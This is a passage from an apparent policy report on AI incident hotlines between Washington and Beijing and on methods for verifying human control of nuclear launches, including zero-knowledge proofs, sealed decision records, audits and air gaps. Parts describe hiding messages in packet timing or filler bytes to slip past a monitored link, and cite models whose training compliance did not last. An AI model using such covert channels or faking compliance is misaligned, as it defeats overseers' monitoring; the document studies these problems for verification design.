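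Exchanging testing standards is easier. Technical specialists in the study thought governments could do it without revealing sensitive methods. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that testing methods are already partly public because so much AI is commercial, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than a secret programme would be. It also argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. American and Chinese engineers could agree, for example, that any model used in missile warning must first be tested on data from failed sensors. Each side would learn what the other considers a serious failure, but not whether the other's model had passed. Checking that would require the inspections in the right-hand column, which states refuse for the reasons already described.

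Joint exercises could test people instead of software. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the United States and Russia use such exercises to demonstrate crisis communication to the other nuclear powers. In an exercise on false alarms, officers from two countries might receive the same invented warning, with one sensor contradicting another, and decide when to call each other and what to say. Neither country would have to reveal its real alarm threshold. The exercise might show, for example, that American officers would wait until they were sure before calling, and that Chinese officers would take the delay as a sign of guilt.

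China's interest in such exercises is uncertain. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, finds that Chinese technical papers on false alarms focus on engineering solutions. It suggests that the armed forces may prefer these to political safeguards, which could slow their reactions. This is a guess about policy based on published research. If it is right, Chinese engineers might be willing to compare tests, but their generals might resist any requirement to call the other side before responding to an alarm.

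### The channel of September 2026

The United States and China have agreed, at least in outline, to talk about AI incidents. In September 2026, before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents.

Lonergan, in an essay for War on the Rocks (2026), compares the two governments' accounts of what Trump and Xi then agreed. The American account announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese passage she quotes says that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, but it doesn't mention a channel or a date.

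These terms leave much unsettled. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any person, but the false report that sent American aircraft towards a Chinese ship that spring came from a chatbot. An official who took the name literally could decide that such a case did not count. The accounts also do not establish who would answer a message or how fast it would reach the armed forces, the step at which the Norwegian notice failed.

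It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, discussed human control of military AI. The governments may regard that conversation as the exchange, but a few minutes between presidents is not the same as officials working through what each side would report.

Writing before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan makes a modest case for the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, which rivals can accept because each wants to avoid an unintended war. She does not consider it arms control, since it restrains neither country's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. Her main precedent is the 1963 hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. She thinks an AI treaty is unlikely for now, because cheating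 would be hard to detect and neither government wants to accept limits before it knows what military advantages AI may bring.

She acknowledges that voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it owed under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Diplomats can also keep meeting for the sake of the talks without making anything safer. Such measures are unlikely to stop a government that has decided to attack, and she expects the nature of AI to limit them further.

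One benefit she names is early warning: once two states have settled into a routine, a departure from it can signal trouble. This is true, but the departure can be misread, just as a dead telephone line can. If Beijing falls silent because an official is waiting for instructions, Washington may take the silence for preparation.

### Whether anyone answers

Waiting for instructions is a problem with China. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. If a minister has to decide whether to take a call, the decision is political, and refusing is a convenient way to show anger.

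Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as not at all used to routine messages that senior officials do not constantly oversee. They would begin with launch notices among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, because officials can send a notice in a fixed format without involving a minister. China already exchanges such notices with Russia. They are also encouraged by a Chinese paper of August 2023, which said that preventing crises should come before controlling them. The same paper attacked the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for less nuclear risk, so it may equally mean that Beijing thinks crisis channels make Americans more comfortable taking risks.

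The American and Russian record is better, though relations were often terrible. Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices alone until June, hoping to bring Russia back. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. But in 2023 both governments also committed to continue launch notices through the centres, whose staff kept testing the line during the war in Ukraine. The arrangements that lasted were cheap, gave both sides the same thing and required neither to reveal how a system worked.

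The centres have survived, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that they have stopped an accidental war, and that they were not designed to handle deliberate threats like those Moscow made over Ukraine. A channel that handles a series of lost drones and minor software faults without trouble could also inspire too much confidence. Leaders might then expect it to work on the first night of a war over Taiwan, when the duty officer in Beijing or Washington might need permission to reply.

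Washington and Beijing could guard against this by copying the American and Russian practice of exchanging test messages. If a person at each end had to answer every two hours, both governments would soon know whether the line worked and was staffed on an ordinary day, though not what the other would say in a crisis.

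## Technical ways to prove human control without exposing the system

A government that receives a reassuring message through a hotline still has to decide whether to believe it. Cryptographers and physicists have tried to provide better evidence, which one side can check without learning the other's secrets. Much of this work began with nuclear warheads. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published in Nature in 2014, describes a paradox in which inspectors have to become confident that an object is a real warhead while learning nothing about it. A state that wants to prove that people control its launches faces a similar problem, but with software and procedures instead of a warhead.

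### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Past treaties between Washington and Moscow limited deployed weapons, which inspectors could count. If a treaty covered warheads in storage, inspectors would have to tell real ones from dummies. Radiation measurements can do that, but they also reveal how the warheads are built.

The older solution is an information barrier. An instrument measures the warhead, a sealed computer analyses the data, and the inspectors see only a green or a red light. The equipment still holds the secret measurement, so both sides have to trust the equipment. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) report in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that engineers had struggled to build an information barrier that both sides would trust.

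The 2014 article proposed never making the secret measurement. It relied on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. If the buckets in each of those pairs match, he can be fairly sure that the tenth pair matches too.

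Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. Bob cannot work out that number, because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, she would have gone undetected only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last, a one in ten chance.

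The warhead test uses bubbles in place of marbles. Its detectors contain a liquid in which passing neutrons leave bubbles that people can count. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 bubbles per detector, and 500 would form in a detector behind a dense part of a reference warhead. The host secretly puts 700 bubbles in that detector in advance, and gives each of the others the number it needs to reach 1,200. The inspectors then place the detectors behind another warhead and switch on a neutron source. If the warhead is identical to the reference, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, the same number that an initially empty detector would collect with no warhead in front of it.

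A dishonest host could prepare a fake warhead and a set of detectors filled to match it. The inspectors therefore decide at the last moment which set of detectors to use with which object. With one real warhead and one fake, they will mismatch detectors and objects half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one successful round and 95 per cent after five.

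Philippe and colleagues made the first physical test of the idea, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a cover instead of warheads. They tested one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones, exposing each ten times. The identical arrangement gave the flat result they expected, and three of the altered ones were clearly different. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline, because chance alone would produce such a difference about 1.3 per cent of the time.

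Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues preferred the inspectors' late choice in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, and thought it could work with many kinds of instrument. But they pointed out that the test proves only that the objects are the same, so a set of empty containers would pass. The inspectors need at least one warhead they know is real, and they need to keep track of it between inspections.

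A failed test can also reveal secrets. If somebody misaligned a detector, the edges of the warhead's parts would begin to show. If the neutron source never came on, the inspectors would see the bubbles the host had put in beforehand, which form a negative image of the warhead. Repeating the test makes cheating harder, but a measurement may take hours, and Marleau and colleagues doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. Later experiments, such as the one in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, compared objects using neutrons of other energies. A 2023 article, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, found that nobody had yet fully worked out an optimal procedure.

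### Who builds the instrument

Somebody has to supply the equipment, whatever the method. If the host builds it, the inspectors may fear that it will show a green light regardless of what it measures. If the inspectors build it, the host may fear that it contains a hidden memory chip or transmitter.

Joint design helps with both fears. Engineers from the two countries can agree on a simple device and each search the plans for hidden functions. But Glaser and colleagues note that the host will probably keep the finished device between inspections, so the inspectors must check it again each time, even if they helped design it.

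Random selection makes rigged detectors easier to catch. Suppose the host makes 20 detectors, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other 19 home to cut open. A host that had rigged one detector would succeed only if the inspectors picked it, a 5 per cent chance. If it had rigged two or more, the inspectors would take at least one of them home. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* reverses the roles. The inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, which works like a fingerprint and makes a swap easy to notice. The host picks some at random to test and destroy.

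This works only if people can recognise a rigged device when they open it, which is much easier with a tube of bubbles than with a computer chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip when the adversary is highly capable. Somebody could alter the chip's silicon during manufacture, and nobody could repair it afterwards. Philippe and colleagues avoided electronics in their detectors for a similar reason, but inspecting launch software requires a computer.

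### Why software is harder than a warhead

For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, experts developed a neutron detector that could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification has relied on physical measurements like this, which trained people on both sides can check against objective standards. No such measurement exists for what an AI system will do. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

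Software is also very easy to copy and change. To deceive warhead inspectors, a state has to build a convincing fake, but to deceive software inspectors, it can show them a version of the program that waits for an officer's approval and load a different one after they leave. Even if the inspectors read every line, they would know only what was in the copy they were shown.

Software has no good equivalent of the reference warhead either. If inspectors choose a warhead from a missile on alert, they can be fairly confident that it is real, because a state is unlikely to keep dummies on its missiles. They could choose a computer in a command post in the same way, but its operators could then change the program before or after the inspection. Most proposals are therefore meant to prove a narrower claim than "this software is safe".

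### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed keeping evidence of each human decision instead of inspecting the software. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that software contains no autonomous option, and they expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive. Their proposal was meant for armed drones and other remotely operated weapons, not nuclear missiles.

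Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If anybody changes a single bit of the file, the code no longer matches, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A state that hands over the hash of a record has made a cryptographic commitment: it has fixed the contents of the record without showing them. (If a record is short enough to guess, a rival could calculate the hash of every possible version and see which one fits. Adding a long random number to the record prevents this.)

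When an operator fires a weapon, the control station saves what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also saves codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which are stored in physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The state keeps this record. A "glass box", named for its public design, calculates a hash of the record and adds the time. A second box on the weapon records when it fired. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. If they later suspect that a machine acted alone, they ask for the record and check it against the hash.

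A match proves that nobody has edited the record since the attack. The two times also show whether a command left the control station before the weapon fired. Everything else stays secret until the state opens the record, and the state might open only part of it.

The hash cannot show whether the original record was misleading. A state could film an officer pressing a button whenever a light came on, and the video would still match its hash. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a command was a particular person's action. They also wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. No nuclear warning centre could meet that standard, because nobody can interpret raw satellite signals without a computer.

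Timing is the other obstacle to using the scheme for nuclear weapons. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects inspectors to see the records months after an attack, once they no longer matter to the fighting. That delay would be absurd after a nuclear launch. Gubrud and Altmann did say that issues of strategic concern might need stronger measures. A nuclear-armed state would instead have to seal records of exercises and false alarms. These records could include when the warning appeared, which other sensors the officers checked and when they reached a decision. Such details are better evidence of human control than a video of somebody turning a key.

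Opening such a record would also show a rival how long the crew took, which some states have good reason to hide. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the officers had at least three minutes without revealing the exact time. It would prove only what the sealed record contained, so it would be no more reliable than the clock that supplied the time. The times attached to the stored codes would also show a thief when nuclear crews practise and how often, although Gubrud and Altmann thought a thief would find only gibberish.

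### Opening 50 records out of 1,000

Suppose a state gives its rival the hashes of 1,000 exercise records, and the rival then chooses 50 at random for the state to open. The state has to hand over the hashes before the rival chooses, because if it knew which 50 it would have to open, it could make sure that those had no problems.

If a share *p* of the records is false and the rival opens *k* of them, the chance of missing every false one is about

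(1 − *p*)^*k*

This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough for 50 draws. If 5 per cent of the records are false, the rival will miss all of them about 8 per cent of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). If 1 per cent are false, it will miss them about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those ten false records, it would have to open about 260, and the state would have to reveal more than a quarter of its exercises. (The formula gives nearly 300, which is too high because the rival never opens the same record twice.)

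A single false record would be even harder to find. Fifty draws would miss it 95 per cent of the time, and that record might come from the one exercise in which the crew let the computer decide.

Random audits work much better when records are plentiful. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would find misreporting of just 0.1 per cent of a data centre's traffic with 96 per cent confidence, however much traffic there was. A nuclear force holds far fewer exercises than the millions of records a data centre produces each day, so a rival that wants the same confidence has to see a much larger share of them.

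Suppose the rival opens all 1,000 records and every one is genuine. It now knows that people made the decisions in those 1,000 exercises, but not whether the state also has a launch route that produces no records. If it thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden automatic route, it should still think so, because the state would pass the audit with or without one. An audit of the Soviet General Staff's records, for example, would have missed Perimeter.

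The second glass box is a partial answer. If every weapon carried one, the record of a weapon firing without a matching command would reveal the violation, which would deter a state from letting its drones attack by themselves. But on a nuclear missile, the box would produce its evidence only after the launch, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors attach anything to their missiles.

### Proofs about a model's tests

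To answer the separate worry that faulty software will mislead the people in charge, a state could try to prove how well its warning software performs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed a way for a company to prove a test score without showing anyone the model behind it. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.)

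The program turns a model into a long series of arithmetic steps. When the owner runs the model on a test question, the program produces a proof that these steps gave the stated answer using the model's secret weights, the numbers it learned in training. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so the owner cannot use one model for the easy questions and another for the hard ones. The owner can add a step that hides the individual answers and publishes only the overall score.

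A state could prove that a fixed warning model raised fewer than ten false alarms on 10,000 agreed simulations. Its rival would learn the score and something about the type of model, but not the weights. The rival could later challenge the state to prove that the same model had produced a particular alarm. The state can produce that proof minutes or longer after the alarm, so it would not delay a real warning.

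Proofs for large models take a lot of computation. In the 2024 tests, each proof for an image-recognition network with about 20,000 parameters took three seconds. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, which is very small by current standards, proving a single step of output took 46 minutes and needed a key file of 219 gigabytes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The computation required may have fallen since, but South and colleagues did not think their system was ready for frontier models. A small model that only sorts sensor readings would be a much better candidate than a language model that advises commanders.

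The value of such a proof depends on the test. A state could train its model on the agreed simulations until it scored perfectly, and the model might still fail on an unfamiliar reflection off a cloud. Keeping the simulations secret until the day of the test would help. But if a rival wrote them and could repeat the test often, it could make the simulated missiles a little dimmer each time and work out the alarm threshold from the scores. The state would have to limit both the number of tests and the rival's choice of simulations.

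The state would also have to show that the tested model is the one in the warning centre. The challenge procedure does this only for alarms the rival knows about, and the state must either disclose the sensor data that caused the alarm or leave the rival unable to tell whether they are real.

Fujimoto and Benz write that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They also cite experiments in which models followed their instructions during training, but their compliance did not last. Proving that a model answered 10,000 questions well doesn't prove that it will answer other questions well.

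### Seals, chips and gaps

Tamper-evident hardware is meant to show whether anybody has opened or altered a device since the last inspection. The simplest form is a seal on a cabinet. Computers can also use secure boot, in which a chip checks the software at startup and runs it only if it is an approved version. Together, these could show that a launch console still runs the program inspectors approved, without requiring them to stay in the room or giving them a copy of the code.

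Software hashes would also make repairs less of a problem. When a state fixed a flaw, the hash would change, so the rival would know that the software had changed but not what the flaw had been. However, the rival would not know whether the change was a repair or had removed the need for the officer's approval. To find out, it would need a new inspection or proof, and a state that updated its software every month might soon become unwilling to provide them.

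A seal can fail in several ways. The state might have altered the chip before anybody sealed it, or learned to open the cabinet and close it again without a trace. It might also leave the sealed console alone and use an unsealed one in the next room.

Physical separation is much easier to inspect. If the computers that run the AI have no connection to the equipment that sends launch orders, a person has to relay any decision between them. Inspectors can then check the cables without examining the code. The state reveals the layout of one part of its system, and the rival learns that the AI cannot send an order through that equipment by itself. This seems to be the most promising technical method for nuclear command because it relies on something people can see.

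Published work on separating AI from launch equipment is hard to find. The nearest design, by Cankaya and colleagues, is meant to prevent a company or state from secretly using an AI data centre. All traffic into and out of the building would pass through one monitored link. A device on that link would calculate hashes of the data, and the owner would store the data in case inspectors later asked for some of it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter would give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

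Much of the design aims to block messages hidden in ordinary traffic. A sender can encode information in the exact timing of packets, in the polarisation of light in a fibre, or in filler bytes that nobody normally reads. The device therefore forwards the traffic at new times and overwrites the fields where a message could be hidden, using random numbers that both sides help to choose.

This may be good enough for a data centre, where the owner would have to smuggle out a large amount of data to profit from cheating. Cankaya and colleagues require only that nobody can hide "significant amounts of information". But a launch signal could be a single bit, so a leak too slow to carry a large model's weights in a year could still carry that signal in a second. A monitored link is therefore not a safe substitute for having no link.

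Even a complete gap has two weaknesses. Someone could add a cable or a small radio after the inspectors leave, or build a second route elsewhere. The gap also doesn't stop a machine's recommendations from influencing people. An officer who copies a recommendation from one screen to another carries it across the gap without exercising much control.

### How far the methods have got

Most recent research is instead about how countries could verify limits on the training and mass use of very large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, gives the most detailed overview. It describes six approaches that could each provide separate evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes,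 interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

| Method | Stage reached | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Laboratory test | Metal cubes |
| Sealed records of human decisions | Proposal using existing software | No full trial by 2024 |
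| Zero-knowledge proofs about a model's tests | Working program | Small models |
| Security features in chips | Some versions in common use | Commercial computers |
| Monitored link out of a data centre | Design | Nothing yet |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Weapons and nuclear plants |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot monitor continuously. The most demanding audits would add short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception, and are not yet feasible. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their device in a few months.

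Export controls may give some verification methods their first serious use. The United States restricts where advanced AI chips can go, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checking on those chips would be good practice for verifying international agreements. One relatively established method is a video tour in which an auditor tells the staff where to point the camera. The tour can confirm that a chip is in the right building, but not what it is computing. Military commanders would also be less comfortable than data-centre managers with letting a rival direct the camera.

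None of this transfers easily to nuclear command. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes. A program that classifies missile launches might run on one ordinary server. Their staff-based methods are also weaker when few people need to know a secret. Building Perimeter took many workers, any of whom might have talked, but a handful of programmers could remove an approval step. If a rival invited nuclear officers to report violations, the invitation would be hard to distinguish from an attempt to recruit spies.

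Baker and colleagues distinguish checking what a state declares from finding what it has not declared. Nearly all the methods here check declarations. Finding undeclared large AI projects is at least plausible, since a hidden data centre needs a great deal of electricity and equipment, but a hidden launch route might need only a transmitter and a few receivers.

No one seems to have published a trial of the software methods on a military command system. Altmann wrote in 2024 that his scheme still needed development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. He thought engineers could do the early work in simulations, but that tests on real hardware would need governments to cooperate, as Britain and Norway did in their research on warhead inspection.

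He also suggested that states could begin without a treaty by giving the hashes to an intermediary both sides trust. For nuclear forces, a reasonable first trial would be a few training exercises held for the purpose on equipment with no real codes or AI. The records would reveal little, so the rival could open all of them. The rival would learn almost nothing about how the other state would behave in a war, but both sides would find out whether the clocks agreed, whether the seals survived a year in a command post, and what their officers refused to have filmed.
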